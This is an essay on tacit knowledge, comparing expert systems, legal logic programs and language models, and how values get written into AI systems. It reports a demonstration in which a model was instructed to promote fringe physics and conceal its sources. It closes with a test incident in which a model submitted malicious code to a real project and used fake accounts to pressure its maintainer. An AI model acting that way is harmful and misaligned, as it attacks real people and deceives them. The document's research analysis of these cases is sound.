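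We can test the tacit knowledge explanation by comparing programs that take their rules from experts' judgment with programs that take them from existing documents. If unspoken knowledge was a serious obstacle, the programs based on documents should have done better. Harmon described something close to this in 2018. After the market declined, several old expert-system vendors began selling their inference engines for "business rules", which came almost entirely from companies' own manuals and rulebooks. Banks and government agencies bought many of these engines, and Harmon called business rules a very easy kind of knowledge to capture. Gaines had already reported in 2000 that expert-system techniques were spreading into ordinary business software in this way.

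This is evidence for the sociologists' explanation, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the later programs also ran on better computers and connected more easily to company databases. MATIAS is a counterexample, because its builders had trouble maintaining the rules even though most of its knowledge was already in documents about loan policy.

DEC may once have had better evidence. A group there sorted the problems reported with XCON into wrong descriptions of parts, incorrect knowledge, incomplete knowledge, errors in the order, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. Counts for each category over several years would have shown how often missing knowledge caused a wrong answer, but Bobrow and colleagues list the categories without the counts.

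### Where the sociologists' explanations fit

CabCon is the Nokia system that best fits Collins's account. Collins held that people can work with incomplete rules as long as they can repair the output. CabCon's rules covered too few of the cables that customers wanted, and designers found its proposals clumsy to correct because it had no graphical display. Nurminen and colleagues thought that each fault made the other worse. RFT also fits his account. Its builders found it extremely difficult to collect and maintain experienced engineers' design rules, partly because designers change their goals as they work. The builders dropped that part of the system and kept the screen on which engineers drew circuits themselves.

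The history of the Dipmeter Advisor supports Forsythe's argument. Late in the project, its builders discovered that the expert behind the first knowledge base worked very differently from many of his colleagues. They had treated one person's knowledge as the knowledge of the field, as Forsythe said engineers tended to do. Interviewing several experts at the start would have revealed the difference, so the engineers could have avoided the mistake. Bobrow and colleagues recommended such interviews, and also advised engineers to watch experts solve real problems instead of relying on their descriptions.

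The team behind Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers, found a way to expose unspoken knowledge. Before writing any code, the team wrote a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, describing how the experts worked. The knowledge engineers then tried to design new paper paths by following the document exactly. Wherever they got stuck, they had found something that the experts knew but had not said. The team still expected some knowledge to be missing at every stage, so it built Pride as a designer's assistant.

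Successes like these show that written rules can do much specialised work, more than a reader of Collins or Forsythe might expect. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some knowledge cannot be written down, because builders learned to choose problems that did not depend on such knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a "tar pit". They advised against tasks that required understanding ordinary language or people's intentions, and recommended routine problems that would take an expert an hour or two. Experienced staff also kept working alongside the finished programs. DEC's technical editors kept the interesting orders and left the repetitive ones to XCON.

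A stricter test would have removed those people and counted the errors that reached customers. No company had much reason to try it. Schlumberger, which had built the Dipmeter Advisor, one of the best-known expert systems, later relied on people to pass on most of its expertise. Reid Smith, who had worked on the system and later ran the company's knowledge management, told the 2018 meeting that specialised software for capturing knowledge had not caught on there. He said the company had succeeded instead with "human-to-human transfer of knowledge" through groups of employees who did the same kind of work.

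## Do language models acquire the knowledge that Collins located in communities?

Language models are a hard case for Collins because nobody builds them by interviewing experts. Developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and adjust it when it predicts badly. Some of that text comes from textbooks and journals, but much of it is people arguing, complaining and correcting one another. Collins had said that a knowledge engineer catches the dumplings, which are the things an expert can state, and lets the soup of tacit knowledge drain away. A community's own writing ought to contain some of the knowledge that interviews miss.

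In his dispute with Hubert Dreyfus, Collins committed himself to the view that people can learn a community's concepts through talk alone. On that view, lacking a body should not stop a language model from learning them.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne concede that neural networks "come much closer to embedding themselves in human societies" than earlier kinds of AI did. They count the success of language models as partly a triumph for the sociology of knowledge. But they think the embedding is incomplete, because the models have no access to the conversations in which specialists decide what to take seriously.

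In Collins and Thorne's account, a new scientific idea has almost nothing written about it at first. Specialists discuss it in small groups, where most ideas are abandoned. The rest gradually reach journals and textbooks, as the need for a short lead in the TEA laser did once people understood why it mattered. A model that learns from text therefore encounters an idea after other people have judged it. Collins and Thorne use "spoken" to mean private, so it includes e-mails and text messages between people who already know each other.

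### Eight reasons for ignoring a paper

Their main example comes from a study Collins published in 2014. He sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper arguing that the standard detectors, which use laser beams to measure tiny changes in distance, could not work as their builders believed. Although its author was a physics professor and one physicist called the paper "professionally done", the physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it.

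Collins listed eight reasons for their decision. The physicists gave seven of them, and Collins added the one about training from his own understanding of how science works. The right-hand column below adds where a model might find a trace of each reason in published material.

| Reason for setting the paper aside | Possible published trace |
|---|---|
| Training had directed their attention elsewhere | What specialists read and cite |
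| Unspoken aspects of its style | Comparison with other papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | How often specialists cite it |
| They had never heard of the author | The author's other publications |
| They had never met this article or a similar one by the author | Citations and searches |
| The author had achieved little in science | The publication record |
| The journal and the paper relied on a small circle who cited one another | The pattern of citations |
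| It was a typical anti-relativity paper, and that argument was long over | The history of the dispute |

Collins and Thorne argue from Collins's long fieldwork that nearly all these judgements are tacit and that people acquire them almost entirely through talk in small groups. The survey recorded the physicists' reasons but did not trace where each of them had learned to reason that way, and nobody tested how a language model would assess the paper.

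The list also fits Collins and Thorne's claim less well than they suggest. The physicists could state seven reasons when asked, and most of those concern reputation, which leaves plenty of evidence in print. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. They reply that a model relying on such statistics would reject every radical idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider a strange claim. Joseph Weber, for example, said that an older type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone believed, and his colleagues gave the claim some attention because of who he was. This example supports Collins better than the fringe paper does, because a model would have to learn when to make an exception, and physicists may explain their exceptions only in private.

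### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne ran one experiment, using the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves B with a two-in-three chance.

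In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's version online, or that developers had put in the answer by hand. They conclude that models seem to become cleverer mainly because people write more down. They accept that better designs and training methods also help, but deny that the sudden improvements on puzzles like Fraser's show a new ability to reason.

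One of Collins and Thorne's own trials fits this view poorly. Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT answered correctly, although probably nobody had discussed that version online. Collins and Thorne admit they do not know how the model did it.

In late April 2025 they tried a new version on 20 models, including six versions of ChatGPT, four of Gemini, and others such as Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In this version, survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. A contestant picks box A, the host shows a goat in box C, and the model must say whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models recommended switching to box B. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which can be milked or eaten.

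Fourteen people also replied, after Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle and its solution to them. The researchers rejected four replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat has a two-in-three chance of getting one by staying with A, but only a one-in-three chance by switching to B. One person chose C, where the goat was already visible.

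Even if all four rejected replies had ignored the goats, ten people out of 14 against no models out of 20 is a large difference. But the comparison was not quite equal, because the people had just heard the standard puzzle, which probably drew their attention to what was new in this one. The knowledge that goats are useful when petrol runs out is also not confined to closed groups of specialists. It was surely in the models' training text, and they failed to use it. Collins and Thorne call this kind of failure overshadowing, in which a much-discussed problem so dominates the training text that the model misses a changed detail. For instance, when the cat in the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment was already dead before it went into the box, GPT-4o still gave the standard answer of a 50 per cent chance that it was alive. Collins and Thorne accept that the apocalypse answers could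 also be described as overshadowing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of spring 2025 were poor at noticing what mattered in a question, but it is not evidence about private expert talk.

The test will also be hard to repeat. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two because people will have read their paper, so a correct answer in 2026 would not count against their argument. For a fair test, researchers need to write new puzzles each time and keep them unpublished until the models have answered.

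### Models steered by fringe papers

In a second paper from 2026, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues return to fringe physics and describe how easily they got a language model to produce text promoting it. Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, two physicists at Cardiff University, chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream. The fine structure constant is close to 1/137 and sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it, but no accepted theory predicts its value.

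The team uploaded each set to its own customised version of ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without retraining the model. They told it to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead a reader back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each subject. The physicists then marked the answers out of ten for correctness, along with those of the ordinary GPT-5.1. Two of the eleven questions show the pattern, with both physicists' marks in brackets:

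| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Can a closed mathematical expression give the fine structure constant? | No, only speculative numerical fits (7, 8) | Yes, in several ways (0, 0) |
| Has the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves? | Yes, dozens of events (8, 7) | It has detected real signals, but they are not waves in spacetime (2, 2) |

On the six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary model averaged 7.9 and the steered model averaged 1.4. The authors who were not physicists would have needed help to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

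Collins and colleagues call this a demonstration, and it convincingly shows how fluent prose can mislead a reader who does not know its source. It is much weaker evidence that a model cannot recognise fringe science. The instructions forbade comparing the papers with mainstream physics, which would have exposed them, and a physicist given the same instructions might have written something similar. The ordinary GPT-5.1 gave mostly correct answers without being told to avoid viXra. A more direct test would be to give a model the ten papers mixed with ten orthodox ones, with no instructions about trust, and ask which a specialist ought to read.

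The same paper mentions a more revealing trial, in which the team asked a group of models to write up LIGO's supposed discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not detect such a heavy pair because the frequency of its waves would be too low. Collins, who is not a physicist, wrote the question after spending 45 years among physicists. Here the models did lack a specialist's alertness. But the limit on neutron stars is in print, and the prompt asked for an article about the discovery, not an opinion of it.

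### Budding's case for tacit knowledge in models

Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" for something that a machine can have by itself. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies counted a rule as tacit knowledge if nobody could simply read it off, but something inside the system corresponded to it and caused the behaviour. This definition excludes rules stored explicitly in a system like Cyc, where a programmer can look them up. It also excludes rules that a system only appears to follow. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs may seem to use the ears when it actually uses the pupils.

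Davies set three conditions. The first, semantic description, requires that the system's inputs and outputs mean something. The second, causal systematicity, requires that a single internal mechanism handle all the inputs that depend on the same fact. The third, syntactic structure, requires that those inputs share a property that sends them to that mechanism.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to three differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If one mechanism produces all three answers, changing it changes them all, whereas changing one of three separately memorised answers leaves the others alone. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a small part of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases of the question and mostly left unrelated facts alone, which is roughly what causal systematicity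 requires.

Davies himself thought that neural networks failed the condition on shared properties, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition, arguing that similar inputs need only have similar representations, since the network can then process them in the same way. She calls her evidence preliminary. Other researchers found that editing a different part of the network worked about as well for changing a fact, so a successful edit may not show where the model stores it.

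Budding's argument makes it harder to claim that a model only repeats sentences it has seen. But it does not contradict Collins, because the location of the Eiffel Tower is written down in guidebooks. Collins asks how anyone could acquire knowledge, which is a separate question from Davies's about how a system holds it. A model might hold physicists' unspoken judgements in the form Davies described if its training text contained enough evidence of them.

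### What physicists' papers reveal about physicists' judgement

High-temperature superconductivity is a good place to look for such evidence. In 1986 physicists discovered that certain copper compounds, called cuprates, carry electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. They still disagree about why, after forty years and thousands of papers.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) had 12 specialists write 67 questions that only someone with deep knowledge of this literature could answer well. Six systems answered them in December 2024. ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. Google's NotebookLM and a program the team built drew on 1,726 experimental papers, most of which the team had collected from the references of 15 review articles that the specialists recommended.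 Specialists then graded the answers from 0 to 2 for balance, completeness, brevity and evidence. They didn't know which system had written which answer, which mattered because many of the researchers worked at Google.

The specialists were surprised at how competent the answers were, but they found the sort of faults Collins would predict. When they asked for evidence of a "quantum critical point", a transition that some theories treat as central to the problem, they had ten kinds of evidence in mind, and the best answers covered only a few. Even the systems that had the right papers missed those that did not use the phrase. Some answers cited early experiments without mentioning that later work had revised the conclusion. Venugopalan and Kim, two members of the team, add in their summary, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (2026), that the systems relying on the open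 web tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones.

NotebookLM did best on balance, completeness and evidence. Its collection was based on reviews that specialists had recommended, so the reading list gave it some of their judgement about what is worth reading. The work that overturned the early experiments was also in print, so the systems had failed to make full use of what specialists had written. The study cannot show how much more they would have gained from hearing specialists talk. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is out of date, as the systems they tested were two years old by December 2026.

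Later evidence suggests that published papers contain a good deal of a community's judgement. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) selected the most cited tenth of each year's papers from about 180,000 publications on superconductivity. A language model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine competing explanations, and about 5,400 papers supported at least one. The scores reproduced patterns that specialists would recognise, such as the rise of explanations based on magnetism after the discovery of the cuprates. The results changed little when the instructions were reworded and somewhat more when a different model was used.

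However, people had already done much of the sorting. Specialists refined the list of explanations and prepared 25 worked examples for the model. Selecting papers by citations also removed most of the work that the community had ignored, so the model did not have to filter it out. Cheng and colleagues judged the results largely by whether they agreed with established understanding, which is also in print. They did not ask physicists for their private views on the nine explanations.

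### The proofs of 2026

Collins and Thorne also make a much broader claim. They say that language models can match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought, and that models fail as soon as they meet a new kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing. Their paper was accepted in February 2026, and events later that year refuted this as a general claim.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company had written its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians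 had worked on for more than 150 years. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

Alpöge contributed a great deal to that proof. According to an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting, but Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Collins could reply that a trained member of the mathematical community had supplied the judgement, though that reply is less convincing for two other results.

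In early November, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much faster a quantum computer can be than an ordinary one on certain yes-or-no questions. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

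On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. The problem is whether something similar always happens in infinitely many dimensions, that is, whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. The website Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model had found the counterexample and that a formal version had passed computer checks.

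No one could have found these answers in the training text, because no one had written them. A defender of Collins might reply that mathematics is what he calls a hypernormal science, one whose members agree so completely about methods that progress means solving set puzzles with enough time and resources. Collins and Thorne had allowed that machines could contribute to such fields, and gave molecular biology as an example. Mathematicians do agree about what counts as a proof, but they had plenty of time to work on the Riemann hypothesis and still lacked the idea they needed. The claim also can never be wrong if every field in which a machine succeeds is afterwards classed as hypernormal.

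It is more useful to ask whether anyone can check the answer. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of systems in which a neural network proposes a move or a proof step, an exact checker accepts or rejects the result, and the network is trained further on that outcome. Such a system can improve without new human writing, which is another reason to doubt that models get better only because people write more.

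### Judgement where nobody can check the answer

A narrower version of Collins's claim still stands. It applies when specialists have to decide whether a new result deserves their time and no test can settle whether it is right. The proofs of 2026 do not test this version, because mathematicians had chosen the problems long before and a computer could check the answers.

Chuma and colleagues think a proof checker leaves much of a community's work undone, because it tests a finished argument but doesn't identify which ideas in it are worth pursuing. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that problems solved with AI often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than usual, partly because the people who prompted the model cannot answer questions about the result. Chuma and colleagues are promoting their own memory hardware as part of the remedy. Tao's observation also concerns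 what people do with a proof, not what models can judge. The problem is not universal, since the experts understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

Mathematicians also use judgement when they decide which of many approaches to a proof is likely to work. They often learn this from colleagues, much as Collins's physicists learned which papers to ignore. The model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture must have been able to find a promising approach, whether or not it did so as a mathematician would. So a model can acquire at least some of this judgement without taking part in the mathematical community, although in mathematics it can practise on problems with a definite answer.

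Language models have had mixed results in everyday research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Code is usually easier to test than a scientific hunch, so a checkable answer does not guarantee success. The figures cannot settle the narrower claim either, because researchers had already decided which tasks were worth doing.

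The best evidence for that claim is that Collins, who learned the subject largely by talking to physicists, has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in tests where judges compared written answers. This shows that talk can be enough to acquire much of a specialist's understanding, but not that talk is necessary, which Collins would have to show to rule out learning from text.

Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from its talk, as Collins did. But specialists control who takes part in their discussions, and Collins and Thorne worry that a model that learned from everybody's speech would learn from cranks as well as experts. This is a good reason not to train a model on indiscriminate recordings, but it does not apply to recordings from a single laboratory.

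### An experiment that would decide it

Suppose 20 gravitational-wave physicists agreed to have their meetings and messages recorded for a year, and then privately marked 200 new papers as worth following up or not. One copy of a language model would receive the recordings, and another would receive the same amount of additional published physics, so that quantity alone could not explain any difference between them. Both copies would judge the same papers, all more recent than the model's training text. So would physicists from a neighbouring field who read the journals but do not attend the meetings.

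The researchers would measure how often each set of judgements matched those of the 20 specialists, and compare that with how often the specialists agreed among themselves. If the specialists would ignore nine papers in ten, a model that rejected everything would agree with them 90 per cent of the time. The test should therefore use roughly equal numbers of papers that the specialists would pursue and papers that they would ignore, including some that look eccentric but that they take seriously.

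Suppose the specialists agree with one another on 85 per cent of the papers. If the copy with the recordings also reaches 85 per cent, while the other copy and the outside physicists stay near 70, Collins is right that specialists share judgements in private talk that they never publish. If the copy trained only on published text reaches 85 per cent as well, he is wrong, at least about this field. If both copies stay near 70, the models lack something that a year of recordings does not supply.

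Repeating the test with the authors, journals and references removed would show how much of the agreement depended on reputation. The researchers should also revisit the papers after several years, because a model that copies specialists perfectly will also copy their mistakes. Getting honest recordings may be the hardest part, since physicists may be less frank about a colleague's paper when they know they are being recorded.

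## What the analysis implies for writing values into machines

Developers who want a language model to be honest, or to avoid doing harm, have to convey what those words require, and they do much of this in writing. Builders of expert systems faced a similar problem. The closest parallel from the 1980s is a program that applied an Act of Parliament. The knowledge its builders needed was already on paper, so they had no expert to interview, and any remaining difficulties came from the text and its use.

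### The British Nationality Act as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 introduced several new classes of citizenship and was controversial. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student working with the logic programming group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into rules without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) estimated in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that the complete Act came to about 500 rules. They ran part of it with APES, the set of tools that Collins and his colleagues also used for their crystal-growing program, and reported that the problem of knowledge elicitation was "almost entirely absent".

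The Act's first clause deals with children born in the country. Slightly simplified, the team's rule was that person *x* becomes a British citizen on date *y* if:

- *x* was born in the United Kingdom
- *x* was born on date *y*
- *y* is no earlier than 1 January 1983
- on date *y*, *x* had a parent who was a British citizen or was settled in the country

Like MYCIN, the program worked backwards from a question. When a user asked whether a boy called Peter was a citizen, it prompted the user for his date and place of birth, then his father's name, and then facts about the father's status. It concluded that Peter was a citizen and, on request, displayed the rules it had used.

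The team still had to revise its rules repeatedly as it read further into the Act. A later section made a man the father only of his legitimate children, and another allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married. Being someone's parent therefore depended on the date, and the team had to change every rule with "parent" as a condition.

A clause about abandoned babies caused more trouble. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The team used Prolog, in which a statement normally counts as false if the program cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program cannot prove that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose.

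A human reader would probably not make this mistake, because the clause obviously exists to protect babies whose parents are unknown. The team fixed the rule so that the contrary counted as shown only if both parents were known and neither qualified. The team also found a gap in the Act itself, which made no provision for parents who turned up later and did not qualify.

### What the program left to people

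Some of the Act's conditions use terms that it does not define, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", and Sergot and colleagues did not try to define them. Their simplest solution was to assume that the condition held and state that assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

They treated official discretion in much the same way. One clause lets the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for ordinary cases and another that applied only if the minister had decided to allow the extension, so the program needed no definition of special circumstances.

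COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, objects in its 2022 review *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* that the program relies on its users to interpret vague terms, although only courts and tribunals can settle what those terms mean. A user who tells the program that he is of good character may get an answer that a court would reject. This matters little for a child like Peter, whose citizenship depends on dates, places and his parents' status, but much more for an adult with a criminal record who applies for naturalisation.

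### Leith's criticism

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and soon became sceptical of them. In 1986, after moving to a law school in Belfast, he attacked the Imperial College work in "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". The next year, a B. Bloomfield wrote about the dispute in *The Guardian*, and Robert Kowalski of the Imperial College group replied. This was presumably the Bloomfield who was then arguing with Michie about rule induction as a sociologist.

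In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) again argues that the law has no core of settled meaning that a programmer can extract, because its meaning develops as people with opposing interests argue over it. He asks readers to imagine two litigants in court, each waving a printout that supports his side. His evidence includes interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. The barristers valued knowing how to get things done in court above knowing the content of the law, and one said that hardly any cases were so clear that the choice of judge didn't matter.

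Barristers are a biased source on this point because they mostly see cases that people think are worth fighting over. Most children born to British parents become citizens without anyone consulting a lawyer. Leith also accuses the logic programmers of misusing counterfactuals, but the 1986 paper treats these as a serious difficulty. Where the Act refers to someone who would have become a citizen if he had not died, the team worked out what the drafters probably meant and wrote extra rules to cover the case. Leith admits that his original article could perhaps have been more measured.

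His main point still has force, because the team had chosen an unusually easy law. The Act was largely self-contained, and in the summer of 1983 it was too new for courts to have built up decisions about what it meant. Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases.

In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Marek Sergot defended programs with a single fixed interpretation for the routine administration of complicated laws. For advising citizens or testing proposed legislation, they thought a program should contain several, possibly conflicting interpretations. Including several interpretations addresses Leith's objection that lawyers disagree, but someone still has to write each one and decide which to follow.

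### Principles, ratings and scoring guides

Instructions about values consist largely of terms like "good character". Developers of language models have several ways of conveying what they mean by such terms, and most developers combine these methods.

One way to put values into a machine is to write principles for it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described the basic method in *Constitutional AI*. A model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten replies. Next, the model compares pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices guide further training. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why.

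Another way is to collect ratings. People see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second neural network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. This resembles rule induction, since the raters make decisions without having to explain them.

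Scoring guides are closer to the rules that knowledge engineers obtained from experts. Specialists list what a good reply should contain and assign points to each item, and a language model usually marks the replies. For *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. *HealthBench* was built to test models, but developers also use scoring guides to train them.

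Suppose a woman writes that she has a sudden headache, the worst of her life. A physician might award a reply 10 points for telling her to get emergency care and 5 for asking about a stiff neck, and deduct 8 for suggesting that it is probably migraine. A reply that tells her to get emergency care, doesn't ask about her neck, and suggests that it is probably migraine gets 2 points out of 15.

### Who decides what a principle means

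Two people could apply the principle "be honest and kind" differently when a user asks for an opinion on his dull first novel. One might tell him that the book is dull and suggest improvements, while the other might praise the best chapter and mention the pace in passing. Both could defend their replies by quoting the principle.

In law, a judge would settle such a question. A model trained on written principles does much of the interpreting itself, deciding whether its own draft was honest or kind enough. Anthropic acknowledges this in its constitution and asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the document most coherent, based on the company's explanations and Claude's understanding of the company's intentions. Developers can inspect the results and retrain the model, but they cannot review every interpretation as it happens.

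*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with the legal system. The researchers had a panel of language models apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots. The panel's judgements were more consistent after the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, and also when they told the panel how to interpret the rules. But consistent judgements can still be wrong, because models trained on much the same text may share a mistaken reading.

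In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which two reasonable principles conflict. They found more than 70,000 in which the replies of twelve leading models differed significantly. They designed the scenarios to force a choice, so the number does not show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Some of the differences must also come from companies wanting different things. But the researchers traced many of them to contradictions and ambiguities in the written principles.

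Ratings avoid the problem of putting values into words, but each rater still has to decide what "better" means. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why raters disagree. Often neither rater had made a mistake, and they disagreed because the request was unclear, they wanted different styles, or they had different views on whether the model should have refused.

A reward model can easily hide such disagreements. If 60 of 100 raters choose reply A over reply B, the formula puts A's score ahead by the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 found the replies almost equally good, or 60 felt strongly that A was right and 40 felt just as strongly that it was wrong. In either case, further training pushes the language model towards replies like A for everybody.

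Specialists do not necessarily agree with one another. The judges of MYCIN's advice split evenly over one of its prescriptions, so a scoring guide written by those who approved of it would have rewarded a treatment that the others rejected. Whoever uses the guide to mark a machine's replies also has to interpret it. If a criterion requires a reply to explain a drug's risks adequately, the marker has to decide what counts as adequate, as MYCIN's users did.

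### Whose assumptions enter

Some assumptions end up in a program because it needs an answer that the text doesn't provide. The nationality program had to record when an abandoned baby became a citizen, but the Act did not specify this. Sergot and colleagues thought the logic of the clause pointed to the date of birth, but they used the date the baby was found, because nobody could be expected to know exactly when the baby was born. The choice was sensible and they reported it openly, but a user of the program would probably never have known that anyone had made it.

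Collins and colleagues point out that everyday writing on the internet contains a great deal of racism and misogyny, so developers have to correct a model after it has learned from that text. They worry that anyone who can remove unwanted views this way can also deliberately insert their own, which they call "malignment". They showed that this is possible by customising versions of ChatGPT to promote fringe physics, but gave no evidence that any large developer does it.

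Publishing the principles lets outsiders object to them. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI described asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and comparing their views with its written rules. They mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. But OpenAI chose the questions and kept the final decision. Forsythe's migraine project had a similar limit, since the fieldwork corrected what the program told patients but not the program's purpose.

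Ratings are harder to examine because they record the raters' assumptions only as numbers. The names and qualifications of the specialists who write scoring guides may make the guides seem more reliable than they are. Physicians are the right people to judge whether medical advice is safe, but less obviously whether it answers what a patient wanted to know, which the neurologists in Pittsburgh had predicted badly. A developer could ask patients to write some of the criteria, which would cost little compared with training a model.

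### Collins on the moral compass

Collins thinks the trouble goes deeper than the choice of raters or principles. Collins and Thorne mention two earlier papers on how people build a moral compass and how they assess their own expertise before making a claim. They say that language models make claims without assessing their own expertise, and cannot build a moral compass the way people do.

In one of those papers, *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins starts by noting that ChatGPT would state fabrications as fluently as facts. He attributes this to the order in which a model learns. Children acquire the basis of their morality from the people who bring them up, which sociologists call primary socialisation, and do most of their reading later. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, and its developers then try to align it with accepted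 ethics, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He allows that a future model might acquire an equivalent of a child's early upbringing if it understood speech and recognised objects well enough.

Collins describes the order accurately, but it does not follow that the order matters. People sometimes change their moral views profoundly as adults, for instance after a religious conversion, and nobody thinks the new views are unreal because they came late. Collins would need to show that values acquired late are less reliable in practice. Evidence from 2026 on how models behave bears on this more directly than evidence about how they were trained.

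### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was examining Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, while Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

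The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, its answers often described the attack as harmful.

The model therefore had the relevant knowledge, at least in the sense that it could state it. Forsythe, who distrusted interviews as evidence of behaviour, would have recognised this gap between what the model said and what it did. The result is also awkward for Collins, who prefers to use conversation to test whether someone has absorbed a community's understanding. A model might discuss ethics well enough to pass as a thoughtful member of society and then attack a stranger's software.

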